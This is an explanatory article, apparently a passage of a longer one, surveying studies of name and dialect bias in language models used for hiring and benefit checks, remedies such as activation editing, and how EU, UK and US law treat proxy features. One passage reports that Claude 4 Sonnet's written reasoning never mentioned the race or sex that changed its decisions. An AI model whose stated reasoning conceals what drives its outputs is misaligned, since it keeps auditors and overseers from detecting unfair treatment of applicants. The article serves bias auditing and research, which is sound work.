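| Llama-3.3-70B (Meta) | November 2024 | −0.16 points (may be chance) |
| GPT-5.4-mini (OpenAI) | March 2026 | −0.14 points (may be chance) |

Of the 13 later models, seven clearly favoured Black names, two did so weakly, and four showed no reliable difference. GPT-3.5-turbo favoured men by 1.92 points, while ten of the twelve later models tested for sex differences favoured women, by up to 5.80 points.

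Gao and colleagues suggest that developers first overcorrected the bias and then adjusted the models towards neutrality. This is plausible, but the test included only one model from 2023, and the two Llama models differ greatly even though they were released four months apart. The larger one showed almost no racial gap, so size may matter as well as age.

An average gap also doesn't show how often a name changes the outcome. Llama-3.1-8B gave the two candidates different answers in 3,643 pairs, or 15%, five times its average gap. Most of these differences cancelled out in the average, but an applicant can still lose an interview because of a name. *Bias in the Tails* (Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in nearly a million résumé summaries written by four models. When the name changed, the facts in the summaries stayed largely the same, but the evaluative language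 varied slightly, mostly in the most extreme summaries. When another model made simulated hiring decisions from the summaries, its decisions were unstable in both directions, which an audit of average gaps could easily miss.

### Why the results conflict

Studies disagree partly because they ask models different questions. Törnberg (2026), in *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, inserted names into 211 short biographies and had 19 models answer yes-or-no questions about 39 traits. All 19 rated people with Black names (by an average of 3.1 points) and Arab names (by 7.6 points) as more hireable than people with White names. Yet 18 of the 19 rated people with Black names as less self-disciplined, by an average of 6.0 points. Törnberg attributes this to developers correcting the judgement that auditors check most often and leaving the related stereotypes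 in place.

Many of the differences in traits were small. Only 116 of the 2,964 combinations of model, ethnic group and trait showed a statistically significant difference after correction for the number of tests. The differences still went in the same direction in a notable number of models, but all the models were tested on the same biographies and names, so their results are not independent.

*Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026) tested how five models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o-mini, estimated salaries from résumés. It used twelve versions of each of 2,484 résumés, one for each combination of two sexes and six ethnic groups. All five models estimated higher average salaries for the male versions, by between 0.98% and 2.82%. This seems to contradict the callback results, in which most later models favoured women.

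However, the male and female versions also differed in wording. A man's résumé might contain "decisive" and a woman's "empathetic". In a follow-up with 300 résumés and four models, Keita and colleagues varied the name line (name, title and pronouns) separately from this wording. A male name line raised the salary estimate by 1.2% to 1.5% in three models when the prompt described an ordinary recruiter. When the prompt described a senior expert with fairness training, the effect was significant in only one model. The masculine wording raised the estimate in every case. A study that attributes the whole difference to the name will therefore overstate the name's effect.

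Ethnic differences in salary varied from model to model. On average, the Asian versions ranked highest and the White and Native American versions lowest. But when the researchers asked four models to identify the candidate's group, the models labelled only 8% of the White versions as White, and mostly answered that the group couldn't be determined. The White versions may have ranked low partly because they lacked a clear ethnic signal.

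How much bias a model shows can depend on its prompt. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) found almost no bias with simple hiring prompts that told the model not to discriminate. When they added an employer's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page, gaps of up to 12 points appeared, always in favour of Black and female candidates. In Mistral Small, an open-weight model, the gap between Black and White candidates rose from 2 to 11 points.

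Asking three commercial models to reason before answering removed the gap, but the gap returned when the prompt told them to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Selective hiring may leave more room for bias because it involves more close decisions than accepting nearly everyone. The bias was about as large without the careers page's statements about diversity, which the researchers had suspected were the cause.

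Karvonen and Marks examined 63 résumés for which changing the candidate's apparent race or sex had reversed the decision of Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet. The model's written reasoning never mentioned either trait, so reading it did not reveal the bias. An employer that uses a different prompt can't rely on a published test of the same model. These tests also covered only hiring, so they don't show whom a model would flag for benefit fraud.

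### When the text gives no answer

Other tests force a model to guess. *Name-Bias in Large Language Models* (Bhetwal, Mert and Whitehouse, 2026) tested small models that run on a user's own hardware. Each model filled in the blank in 30 sentences, such as one about someone who had just turned 45, by choosing between two first names that were popular in the 1980s or the 2010s. The abstract mentions six models, but the results cover five, with 60,000 responses from each.

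The order of the names had by far the largest effect. Depending on the model, the odds of choosing the first name were between 2.5 and 22 times the odds of choosing the second. The researchers shuffled the order to keep this from distorting the other comparisons. The models also tended to choose female names, names from the 1980s and more popular names. The preference for White-associated names was the weakest, and two of the five models showed the opposite preference.

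Some of these choices may not be biased. A person who recently turned 45 is more likely to have a name from the 1980s than from the 2010s, so choosing the older name is a reasonable use of information about age. One model, Mistral, tended to choose female names for a sentence about a fight with a spouse, which is harder to justify. Any real effect on people is also uncertain, because few decisions involve choosing a name to fill a blank.

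Pelosio and colleagues adapted BBQ, a set of test questions that probes stereotypes about nationality, by replacing nationalities with typical first names. The correct answer to each question they used is "unknown". In one example, an estate agent is selling two homes, one owned by Santhosh's family and the other by Hussein's, and the question is which one is hard to sell because it smells. The text doesn't say, so a model that names either family has guessed.

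The table converts the models' accuracy and bias scores into the share of questions each model guessed on and the share of those guesses that matched the stereotype. Guesses unaffected by stereotypes would match it about half the time.

| Model | Guessed, nationality stated | Of these, stereotyped | Guessed, names only | Of these, stereotyped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 5% | 84% | 3% | 58% |
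| GPT-4o-mini | 19% | 77% | 14% | 55% |
| Claude Sonnet | 18% | 80% | 12% | 65% |
| Claude Haiku | 62% | 73% | 59% | 58% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 10% | 74% | 6% | 59% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 16% | 68% | 15% | 59% |

The models stereotyped people less when given names instead of stated nationalities, but they still did so. The difference is possibly because a first name is only a weak sign of nationality. Mohammed is among the most common names for babies in Britain. When the text contained the answer, the models were nearly always right and the stereotyping almost disappeared, so the danger is greatest when a model has to judge people on little evidence.

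### Names with a token of their own

Researchers who use name-swap tests assume that the two names differ only in what they suggest about a person. Nayeem and Rafiei question this assumption with a method they call NameTrace. They took 497,583 first names from Florida's voter register, which also records ethnicity and sex, and checked which names were a single token in the tokenizers (the programs that split text into tokens) of 12 families of language models. Fewer than 5% of the names (23,095) were a single token in at least one tokenizer, and 4,052 were a single token in all 12.

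Among 7,469 relatively common names with a clear group association, 47.2% of White-associated names were a single token in at least one tokenizer, compared with 17.6% of Black-associated names. The share ranged from 12.1% for names associated with Black women to 64.8% for names associated with White men.

The study measures the gap in odds, the chance that a name is a single token divided by the chance that it isn't. The shares above give odds of 0.89 for White-associated names and 0.21 for Black-associated names, a ratio of 0.24. This gap is partly explained by differences in how common and how long the names are. After controlling for both, the odds relative to White-associated names were 0.42 times as high for Black-associated names, 0.47 times for Hispanic-associated names and 1.55 times for Asian-associated names. With a ratio of 0.42, if a White-associated name had a 47% chance of being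 a single token, a Black-associated name of the same length and frequency would have about a 27% chance.

"Frequency" here means the number of Florida voters with the name. A name may be common in Florida but rare in the books and websites that developers use to build tokenizers. The remaining gap may therefore exist because some groups' names appear less often in that text, rather than because of a flaw in how tokenizers work.

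The researchers then tested whether the difference affects what happens inside a model. They matched 200 single-token names with 200 names of two or three tokens. The names in each pair belonged to the same ethnic group and sex and had similar length and frequency. They used half the pairs to set up the method and the other half to test it, on three small models.

Each name's score is based on the adjectives a model was inclined to use about the person partway through its computation. Each adjective's probability is multiplied by a weight, and the results are added. In a prompt about a fellowship, "excellent" has a weight of 5.00, "promising" 0.94 and "lacking" −3.13, so moving one percentage point of probability from "lacking" to "excellent" raises the score by 0.08. The next table shows how much higher the single-token names scored on average, and the difference at the last stage of the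 computation.

| Judgement | Difference inside the model | At the model's output |
|---|---|---|
| Promise (fellowship) | 0.131 | Smaller |
| Competence (hiring) | 0.072 | Reversed |
| Cause for concern (health) | 0.059 | Reversed |
| Trustworthiness (lending) | 0.051 | Still positive |

The gaps also varied widely between models, which the averages don't show. They were much larger in Qwen than in Llama, and in Ministral the lending gap was negative.

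These results do not show that a model treats people with fragmented names worse. In hiring, the difference measured inside the model had reversed by the output, so it would have predicted the wrong outcome. The lending result comes from adjectives, not loan decisions. In a further experiment, the researchers changed the internal representation of a name to make it more or less favourable, and the model's later choice shifted accordingly. Such representations can therefore influence a choice, but the experiment does not show that the number of tokens normally does. Nayeem and Rafiei say they have not isolated tokenisation as a cause, because they couldn't observe how often each name appeared in training.

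Still, their findings make name-swap tests harder to interpret. If a model gave single-token names a 1-point advantage in callbacks and otherwise ignored names, a researcher who tested a random selection of the 7,469 names would find that White-associated names led by about 0.3 points (47.2% minus 17.6% of one point), and might attribute this gap to racial stereotypes. A group whose names are more often fragmented would get fewer interviews whatever the cause, but the developer would need to know the cause because correcting stereotypes would not fix the problem.

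It would be better for auditors to test both single-token and multi-token names and report the results separately than to compare only names with the same number of tokens. A test limited to single-token names would leave out nearly nine in ten of the names associated with Black women, including those most likely to have poor coverage. Bhetwal and colleagues found that the number of tokens had little effect on which names their models chose, but they used only the 500 most popular names for each sex and decade, so their data probably included few names that are split into many tokens.

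### African American English and other dialects

Dialect can identify a community even when a text contains no names. African American English has its own consistent grammar, in which "They be feeling too real" describes something that happens regularly. In *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (2024), Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues showed language models tweets in this dialect and in standard American English and asked what the writers were like. They tested 12 versions of five models, the newest of which was GPT-4.

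The older models associated African American English with words such as "ignorant", "lazy" and "stupid", which White Americans had applied to Black people in surveys from the 1930s. Across the models, speakers of the dialect were matched to less prestigious jobs. In a hypothetical murder trial, the models also chose the death penalty more often when the defendant's statement was in the dialect. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 gave only positive descriptions of African Americans when asked about them directly. Training with human ratings had improved these descriptions but had not changed the models' responses to the dialect.

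*A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms* (2025) points out that the instructions for translating the tweets into standard English allowed crowdworkers to change vocabulary and formality. Part of the measured effect may therefore come from these changes rather than from the dialect. But Hofmann and colleagues also tested single features, such as dropping "is", and found that each one evoked stereotypes.

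Language models' bias against dialects extends beyond American English, and it is not simply a matter of treating any departure from the standard language as a mistake. *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects* (2025) compared German dialects with standard German in which a program had altered about half the words. The models showed a stronger bias against the dialects than against the altered text for every trait except friendliness.

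The bias has persisted in newer models. In a second experiment, Törnberg tested 19 models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, on 35 pairs of texts with the same content in both dialects. When asked whether a person was hireable, the models answered "yes" 30.5 percentage points less often for African American English. In the experiment with names, Black names had raised the share of "yes" answers by 3.1 points. An employer who tested only names would conclude that these models slightly favour Black applicants, and would miss that they could severely disadvantage applicants who write in the dialect.

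The largest gap, 77.4 points, was for professional tone. This is weaker evidence of prejudice, because the question is partly about social conventions and a model may have learned what employers consider professional. That explanation doesn't apply to intelligence, which 16 of the 19 models rated lower in the dialect versions. The experiment used only a small number of constructed texts. Hofmann and colleagues had found that texts with more dialect features evoke stronger stereotypes, so everyday writing, which may contain fewer of these features, might evoke weaker ones.

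*LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) tested six models on 17,479 real tweets in the dialect. Another model translated each tweet into standard English and then back into the dialect, so that the researchers could separate the effect of dialect from translation errors. The six models labelled the original and both translations as positive, negative or neutral. When a model gave both dialect versions the same label, it gave the standard English version a different one 13% to 48% of the time, depending on the model.

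The upper end of this range is misleading. In the two worst models, Llama-3.1-70B and a version of DeepSeek-R1, the reported figures imply that even the two dialect versions of a tweet received the same label only about half the time, so much of their disagreement is general unreliability. The results from the other four models are much better evidence of an effect of dialect, because the two dialect versions received the same label at least nine times in ten, while 13% to 21% of the stable labels changed in standard English.

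*Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026) found that a model showed stronger bias when it compared texts in the two dialects directly than when it judged each text separately. Using a model to rank job applicants against one another could therefore do more harm than using it to score them individually.

### Removing names, rewriting dialect and editing the model

The simplest remedy is to delete names before a model receives the text. Manchanda and Shivaswamy had a language model remove the names of people, places and organisations, and reported better results on two practical text-comparison tasks. A story loses little useful information this way, but a résumé would lose the names of employers and universities, which are relevant to hiring decisions.

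A résumé without a name can still contain clues to ethnicity. Karvonen and Marks added a line about a university alumni group to résumés without names. Some mentioned Howard or Morehouse, which are historically Black institutions, and others mentioned Georgetown or Emory, where most students are White. The language models favoured candidates with links to the Black institutions. The researchers couldn't rule out that the models were reacting to something else about the universities, such as their prestige.

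A similar remedy for dialect is to translate everything into standard English first. This prevents a model from reacting to the dialect, but *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* objects that it also erases the writer's voice. It isn't clear that the resulting judgements would be more accurate either, because the study of tweets showed that translation changes many labels but not which labels are correct. A translator may also lose distinctions that standard English doesn't mark in its grammar, such as the one expressed by the habitual "be".

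Editing a model's internal representations avoids changing the text. Karvonen and Marks first calculated the average vectors inside a model for texts about, say, Black and White people. The difference between the averages gives a direction, *u*, that represents race. For any new vector *v*, they replaced the part that lies along this direction with a neutral value, *b*, halfway between the two groups:

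new vector = *v* − (*v*·*u* − *b*)*u*.

Here *v*·*u* measures how far *v* extends in the direction *u*, which has a length of 1. In an invented example, if the average along this direction is 5 for White candidates and 1 for Black candidates, the edit sets every candidate's value to 3 and leaves the rest of the vector unchanged.

In four models with public weights, this reduced the gaps to below 2.5 points and usually below 1. It also reduced the bias linked to universities, even though the researchers had calculated the direction from texts that stated or implied race in other ways. Scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell by 0.1 points in Mistral Small and by 3.7 points in the smaller of two Gemma-3 models. In settings without bias, the share of candidates accepted changed by at most 1.8 points.

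*LLMs Silently Correct African American English* used a related technique to make models continue a text in the writer's dialect. The researchers calculated the average difference between a model's internal representations of the two dialects and added part of it at four layers. When the preceding text was in African American English, the models chose the matching continuation 18 to 24 points more often, though still only 50% to 66% of the time. Agreement between sentiment labels for the two dialects rose by 4 to 14 points. Five of the six models became less than 5% worse at predicting standard English on the usual measure, but Phi-3 became 19% worse.

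Developers can also retrain a model on paired texts so that it gives the same answer to both. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* tried this and reduced the bias for only a few traits, including stupidity and sophistication. Retraining and internal edits require access to a model's weights, which an employer renting a commercial model over the internet usually doesn't have.

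## Which correlated features count as proxies in law and ethics?

Developers can't decide which features to remove as proxies from correlation with a protected characteristic alone. *The Algorithmic Racial Proxy*, an article in the *California Law Review*, points out that nearly every input to an algorithm correlates with race in some way. Tschantz concludes that anyone who tries to catch all proxy discrimination must either define it artificially narrowly or disallow almost all classification. A benefit office that dropped every feature correlated with ethnicity would probably lose income, rent, address and family size, leaving little to predict with.

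Philosophers and lawyers have therefore looked for criteria beyond correlation. The earlier example of 1,000 claimants makes their answers easier to compare. The office's trained model flags people whose surname is spelled differently in two registers, a mismatch that is six times as common in group B as in group A. In the original version, the mismatch is unrelated to errors within either group, while in the variant it adds 4 percentage points to the error rate in both. In a third case, an office has no model, and a manager who distrusts group B writes a rule by hand to flag such mismatches because B's members have them.

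### Predictive value that comes through membership

According to law professors Prince and Schwarcz, as Hellman summarises their account, a feature is a proxy if it predicts the outcome only because it correlates with the protected characteristic. The test is whether the feature still predicts the outcome after controlling for each person's group. The spelling is a proxy in the original example, where it no longer predicts anything, but not in the variant, where it still adds 4 points.

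Tschantz quotes a looser wording from Prince and Schwarcz, which requires the usefulness to come from the disparate impact only "at least in part". Under that wording, the variant also involves a proxy, because 5 of the 9 points the model learns come from group membership. The difference matters in practice because few real features have an effect of exactly zero once the group is known.

This account is attractive because it fits the purpose of the law. An insurer barred from using a genetic test would defeat the ban if its model identified the same people through a patients' group.

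Hellman objects that Prince and Schwarcz's account excludes the most familiar proxy, the ZIP code. Suppose a lender's model, trained without racial data, relies on ZIP codes and turns down a disproportionate number of Black and Latino applicants. ZIP codes also indicate wealth and income, so they would help predict repayment even among people of the same race. Under the strict test, they are therefore not a proxy for race. Prince and Schwarcz could reply that the lender must still justify the disparity, as it would for any neutral practice that harms one group more than another, and that a separate term is useful for features that predict only through their link to a protected trait. This reply is fair, but it is weak where authorities have stopped enforcing the general rule that such disparities must be justified.

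Applying the account also requires knowing why a feature is predictive. Weerts and colleagues give the example of a hiring algorithm that judges applicants' qualifications by their vocabulary. If education both enlarges vocabulary and weakens religious belief, the algorithm will disadvantage religious applicants, but religion has nothing to do with why vocabulary predicts qualifications. Prince and Schwarcz would not call this proxy discrimination. The surname could count as a proxy or not, depending on why its spelling predicts errors. If discrimination by employers leaves members of group B with irregular pay, which leads them to make more errors, the spelling predicts errors because it indicates membership in B. If recent migration causes both inconsistent spellings and trouble with official forms, the spelling would predict errors even among members of B.

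### Features that reveal membership

Under a much broader definition, a feature is a proxy whenever it reveals group membership, whatever else it predicts. Tschantz finds this view in the mathematician Cathy O'Neil's remark that a ZIP code is "of course" a proxy for race in a segregated society. Under this definition, the spelling counts as a proxy in all three offices, because a claimant with a mismatch is much more likely to belong to B. Applying the definition doesn't require knowing the causes of errors or the manager's motives.

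Tschantz's counterexample is the genetic test for the sickle-cell allele. The allele is more common in some ethnic groups, so the test result correlates with race. But a doctor who uses the result to predict sickle-cell anaemia is relying on the gene that causes the disease, so it would be odd to call the result a proxy for race.

One repair, which Tschantz attributes to Kraemer and colleagues, is to compare strengths. A feature counts only if the protected characteristic predicts the outcome better than the feature does. This clears the sickle-cell test, since race is a much poorer guide to the disease than the allele. It doesn't clear the spelling. In the original version, recorded error rates differ by 10 points between the groups and by 5 points between varying and matching spellings. In the variant, the differences are 12 and 9 points. (These gaps are comparable because both traits divide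 the claimants into 200 and 800.)

Anupam Datta and colleagues proposed a stricter test, in which the feature and the characteristic must each predict the other. The spelling does poorly on this test, because 40% of B's members have matching spellings and 40% of the people with varying spellings belong to A. Tschantz applies the test to a gym with separate locker rooms for men and women. A locker's number is enough to determine its user's sex, but nobody could guess the number from the sex, so the number fails the test. Datta answers that a model can work out the locker room from the number, and the room is the proxy. Even so, the test can wrongly flag a model. A model that used the locker room to predict which exit someone will take would be relying on the building's layout rather than on sex.

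If the law required a proxy to match race perfectly, almost nothing would count. In the 2023 case that ended race-conscious university admissions in the United States, Justice Clarence Thomas argued that laws passed after the Civil War to help "freedmen" were race-neutral, because not all Black Americans had been slaves. *The Algorithmic Racial Proxy* replies that a variable perfectly correlated with race may not exist. It also contrasts Thomas's reasoning with *Rice v. Cayetano*, a Supreme Court case about an agency that manages land and resources for Indigenous Hawaiians. Only descendants of people who lived on the islands in 1778 could vote for its trustees. This rule allowed some White residents with a remote Hawaiian ancestor to vote and excluded Polynesians without one, yet the court held that ancestry was a proxy for race.

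The article concludes from such cases that judges treat the link between race and a proxy as self-evident even though they are making a political choice. Programmers now make the same choice, often with less explanation, for instance when they remove ZIP codes from a model but keep other features that correlate with race just as strongly.

It also questions whether a characteristic and its proxies are separate things. When the Supreme Court had to decide whether Bhagat Singh Thind, an immigrant from India, was White, the question put to the Court mentioned his caste, ancestry and birthplace. Officials had used such features to assign people to a race in the first place. Having a particular surname may likewise be part of belonging to a community. Hellman accepts this possibility but thinks it often makes no practical difference. An employer who refuses to hire wheelchair users discriminates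 against disabled people, whether using a wheelchair is a proxy for disability or part of it.

### Features chosen in order to discriminate

In American constitutional law, the test is motive instead. In *Feeney* (1979), the Supreme Court considered a Massachusetts law that gave veterans priority for state jobs at a time when 97.7% of veterans were men. The court held that the law would be sex discrimination only if the legislature had chosen it "because of" its effect on women, not merely in spite of it. By this standard, the manager's hand-written rule uses a proxy, but the two trained models do not. Hellman observes that machine learning would then involve almost no proxies, because the procedure that selects the features has no motives.

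Some philosophers hold that people discriminate on the basis of race only when they treat race as a reason. Hellman considers an employer, Jack, who consciously rejects race as a factor but unconsciously rates a Black applicant, Jamal, as less qualified. These philosophers would say Jack has not discriminated by race. Hellman disagrees, because Jamal's race caused the lower rating, and Hellman thinks that is enough. If causation is enough, a trained model can also discriminate by race.

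Judging by motives also gives an advantage to organisations that know little about their own systems. The legal scholars Larry Alexander and Kevin Cole, whom Tschantz cites, concede that an institution is free of prejudice if it doesn't know why its criterion works. But once it finds out, they argue, continuing to use the criterion is hardly different from having chosen it for that reason. An office that audited its model and learned that the spelling worked only by picking out group B would therefore lose an excuse it could have kept by not looking. Westreich and Grimmelmann, also in Tschantz's survey, warn that such a rule would discourage employers from examining their models.

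A bad motive clearly matters for blaming the manager, but it is much less useful for deciding which model features need attention, because people wrongly flagged are in the same position whatever the motive.

### Features that compound an earlier injustice

Another way to separate troubling correlations from harmless ones is to look at their history. The philosopher Gabrielle Johnson holds that a feature is a proxy if discrimination against a group started the chain of causes that led the feature to pick out the people it does. ZIP codes in American cities qualify because past discrimination helped determine who lives where. On Johnson's account, a feature can be a proxy without correlating with the group today.

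How this account applies to the surname check depends on why the registers disagree. If officials once recorded the majority's names carefully and the minority's however they liked, the check would compound that earlier wrong, because the state would be inspecting people for errors it had made in their names. If two conscientious clerks chose different spellings, such as Hossain and Hussain, there may be no earlier wrong to compound, although group B would face just as many needless checks.

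Hellman, who once proposed a similar account and then criticised it, returns to the insurer example. Patients with a genetic disease would seek each other's company even in a perfectly just society, and the insurer could still infer from membership of their online group what the law forbids it to learn from a genetic test. A defender could plausibly reply that the ban on genetic information has a different purpose from the ban on racial discrimination, so its proxies need a different explanation. But this reply gives up the claim that history explains what a proxy is in general. The account may also cover a very wide range of features, since past discrimination has affected income and education too.

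### Treating a feature as if it were the characteristic

Hellman thinks people use the word "proxy" in all these ways, and that its meaning can't settle which account is right. The more useful question is when the law should treat a feature as if it were the protected characteristic. A feature treated this way can still be used, but only with the same strong justification that using race or sex openly would require.

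Which correlated features count as proxies depends on why the law protects characteristics such as race and sex but not, for example, the first letter of a surname. Hellman argues that distinctions by race or sex are especially likely to demean people. On this view, a feature should count as a proxy if the protected characteristic helps to cause the decision through that feature, and if using the feature conveys much the same message as using the characteristic itself. A hiring model that marks down graduates of Wellesley, a women's college, meets both conditions. A university that favours applicants whose parents did not attend college, in the hope of admitting more Black and Latino students, does not use a proxy in this sense, because the preference doesn't demean anyone in the way that a racial one might. ZIP codes are a closer case, and count mainly because many Americans associate them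 with lenders' past refusal to serve Black neighbourhoods.

The verdict on the surname would then vary from place to place. In West Bengal, where officials summoned voters over the difference between "Md" and "Mohammed", many people would understand the rule as a statement about Muslims. Where nobody associates inconsistent spellings with any group, the same rule would convey little. Hellman's account therefore explains well why it is insulting to use some features openly, but it explains less well why hidden use of them is unfair. When the feature is one of several hundred in a model that the public never sees, people can hardly find a message in its use, but inspectors still visit them.

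### The European Union

Courts can usually decide whether a case involves direct or indirect discrimination without a general definition of a proxy. That decision largely determines whether the organisation can defend itself. *Algorithmic Unfairness through the Lens of EU Non-Discrimination Law* (2023) lists four main directives, one on race and ethnic origin, one on other characteristics at work, and two on sex. The race directive also covers social security, whereas EU rules on religion and age apply only to employment. A feature that tracked religion but not ethnicity in a benefit check could therefore fall outside the directives, though national law might still cover it.

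Direct discrimination means treating someone less favourably because of a protected characteristic. It requires no bad intent, and an organisation can almost never justify it. In *Test-Achats* (2011), the EU's Court of Justice ruled that insurers could not set premiums by sex, even though sex helps predict claims. Indirect discrimination means applying an apparently neutral rule that puts a group at a particular disadvantage. Such a rule is lawful if it has a legitimate aim and is an appropriate and necessary way to achieve it.

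Most proxies fall under indirect discrimination, but the court treats a feature as the characteristic itself if the two are "inextricably linked". Rejecting a job applicant for being pregnant, for example, is direct sex discrimination. Weerts and colleagues infer from the case law that the feature must be one the person would not have without the characteristic, and that a strong statistical link is not enough. They doubt that a court would treat country of birth as inextricably linked to race, even though all 23 people born in Laos in the Adult census data are recorded as Asian or Pacific Islander.

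The feature must also have significantly influenced the decision. Weerts and colleagues imagine an employee of a women-only gym who is fired for stealing from the changing room. Only women could enter the room, but she was fired because of the theft.

The court applied the idea to customs in *WABE* (2021). It held that an employer's ban on all visible signs of belief was not direct discrimination, since anyone may have a belief. A ban on only large, conspicuous signs could be direct discrimination, because some religions require a head covering. People also wear large political symbols, so the court evidently did not require an exact match between the banned signs and religion.

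A surname with two spellings would probably not be inextricably linked to ethnicity, because 80 members of group A have one. A claimant could argue that a more complex proxy was equivalent to ethnicity if a model combined the spelling with birthplace and language so that it flagged only members of group B. Weerts and colleagues note that it is unclear how complex a combination the courts would accept.

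The case closest to a spelling check is *Jyske Finans* (2017). A Danish finance company had a human-written rule that required extra proof of identity from customers born outside the EU and a few associated countries. The court found no direct or indirect discrimination on grounds of ethnic origin. It reasoned that a country can have several ethnic groups and that the rule did not disadvantage any particular one. This reasoning may make a subtler feature, such as spelling, easier to challenge than birth abroad, which covers people of many origins. A spelling problem that mostly affects one community puts that community at a particular disadvantage.

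The leading judgment on a measure aimed at a place is *CHEZ* (2015), which involved no algorithm. In Dupnitsa, Bulgaria, an electricity company mounted its meters about 1.7 metres above the ground in most districts, but six or seven metres up in one where most residents were Roma. It said it wanted to stop tampering and illegal connections. Anelia Nikolova, who ran a shop in that district and was not Roma, complained that she couldn't read her meter.

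The Court of Justice held that Nikolova could claim discrimination on grounds of ethnic origin because she suffered from the measure alongside the Roma residents. The same reasoning would help the members of group A whose spelling varies. The court left the final decision to the Bulgarian judges but told them that the discrimination was direct if the company had introduced or kept the high meters for reasons related to the ethnic origin of most residents. Relevant evidence included the company's statements that Roma did most of the tampering, and its failure to prove this on the grounds that it was common knowledge. The manager who distrusts group B would be in a similar position to the company.

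If the judges found no such reason, the company could still try to justify its practice. Preventing fraud and keeping the network safe were legitimate aims, but the company would have to show that tampering was a problem in the district, that a less burdensome method would not work, and that the harm to residents was not out of proportion to the benefit. The court indicated that the practice would probably fail the last test, since it stigmatised a whole district and stopped people from checking their own consumption.

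The example of the 1,000 claimants shows how these tests could apply to a trained model. Catching errors is a legitimate aim. If both groups make errors equally often but inspectors overlooked those of group A, flagging by spelling is not an appropriate means, because it finds no more errors than random selection would. If errors come from irregular pay, flagging by spelling finds more errors than random selection would, but it is unnecessary, because flagging people with irregular pay finds about twice as many. The pay model is much easier to defend, although it flags just as large a share of group B. A court would still have to weigh the burden on group B against the errors found.

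### The United Kingdom

The *Equality Act 2010* makes the same distinction between direct and indirect discrimination, and it applies to public functions such as benefit checks. British judges have been stricter than the Court of Justice about when a feature amounts to the characteristic itself. They require an "exact correspondence", meaning everyone the rule disadvantages must have the characteristic. In *James v Eastleigh* (1990), a council let people of pension age into its swimming pool free. Women reached that age at 60 and men at 65, so only men aged 60 to 64 lost out, and the discrimination was direct. The spelling in the example would fail this test because of the 80 people in group A.

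Claims of indirect discrimination are easier to bring against an opaque model. In *Essop* (2017), older and minority ethnic civil servants failed a promotion test more often than their colleagues, and nobody knew why. The Supreme Court held that the claimants did not have to explain the difference. Someone flagged by a model could rely on this ruling to challenge a proven disparity without identifying the feature responsible. The operator would then have to show that the model was a proportionate way to achieve a legitimate aim.

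Public bodies have a further duty to consider equality before they act. *Artificial Intelligence, equality law and human rights* (Ali-Adib, 2025) describes how the Court of Appeal applied this duty to facial recognition in *Bridges v South Wales Police* (2020). The police were trying out trained software whose maker kept some details secret. The court held that they had breached the duty because they had never checked, themselves or through an independent expert, whether the software was biased by race or sex. A public body must make this check even during a trial, and can't rely on the supplier's assurances instead. Because the duty covers only how a public body reaches its decision, the police lost without any finding that the software was biased.

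Ali-Adib, a solicitor at Britain's equality regulator, the Equality and Human Rights Commission (EHRC), says that court cases about AI are rare because they are expensive and need technical experts. The commission funded an Uber Eats driver's claim over facial recognition, which was settled with no admission of liability. British law on trained models therefore rests largely on principles from other kinds of cases.

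The Equality and Human Rights Commission (EHRC) has said more about proxies than the courts have. It announced that it had revised its guidance for public bodies to include examples of data that can act as a proxy for a protected characteristic. *The Public Sector Equality Duty and data protection* (EHRC, 2024) explains how that duty fits with data protection law.

In 2026, the commission turned to job advertisements. The ODI's *Data Ethics Professionals #16*, a notice for a talk by the commission's AI compliance lead, Claire Lesko, describes the commission's work with LinkedIn. Employers can choose who sees an advertisement by attributes such as current employer, education or group membership. The notice calls these potential "hidden proxies" that could steer women towards care and administrative jobs and men towards better-paid technical ones, even if nobody intends to discriminate. It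 treats this as a risk of indirect discrimination, so an employer could still try to justify its choice. By contrast, REC's *Targeted online advertising*, advice from a recruiters' trade body, warns that showing a job only to men because most earlier recruits were male would probably be direct discrimination.

The commission's approach is therefore close to the view that a feature is a proxy if it reveals group membership. This is workable because the label has mild consequences. An organisation using the feature should test its effect and find a justification, but the feature isn't banned.

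### The United States

American law divides claims in a similar way, but disparate treatment generally requires intent or an explicit classification, so it is narrower than direct discrimination in the EU. A government that uses a proxy to select by race must meet the strictest standard of constitutional review. Disparate impact covers neutral practices that fall more heavily on one group. It comes from statutes and regulations, so its reach differs between employment, lending and public benefits.

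Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII, the employment section of the Civil Rights Act, in 1991. An employer can defend a practice as job-related and necessary for the business, but the applicant can still win by pointing to a less harmful alternative. Tschantz cites several scholars who think a trained model passes this test too easily. It uses features because they correlate with performance at work, so asking whether they are job-related is almost circular. Westreich and Grimmelmann would require the employer to show that the model explains performance and doesn't merely correlate with it. The spelling in the original version of the example could never meet that requirement.

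The Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids lenders from discriminating by race, sex, religion, age and other traits but does not mention disparate impact. Lenders' liability for disparate impact has rested on a federal regulation, which an agency can change without Congress.

On 23 April 2025, President Trump signed an executive order to eliminate the use of disparate impact as far as possible and told agencies to give its enforcement low priority. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which handles complaints under Title VII, decided to close its pending disparate-impact cases by the end of September. In November, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau proposed removing the doctrine from the lending regulation. In December, the Justice Department deleted it from its rules for organisations that receive federal money.

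An executive order can't repeal a statute, so workers can still bring their own disparate-impact claims under Title VII. People who depend on public benefits have less protection, because the Supreme Court ruled in 2001 that private individuals can't sue over disparate impact under Title VI, the law on federally funded programmes. That left enforcement to the agencies. States can also set their own rules. California's employment regulations on automated decisions, in force since October 2025, define a proxy as a characteristic or category closely correlated with a protected one, which is much wider than the definition in *Feeney*.

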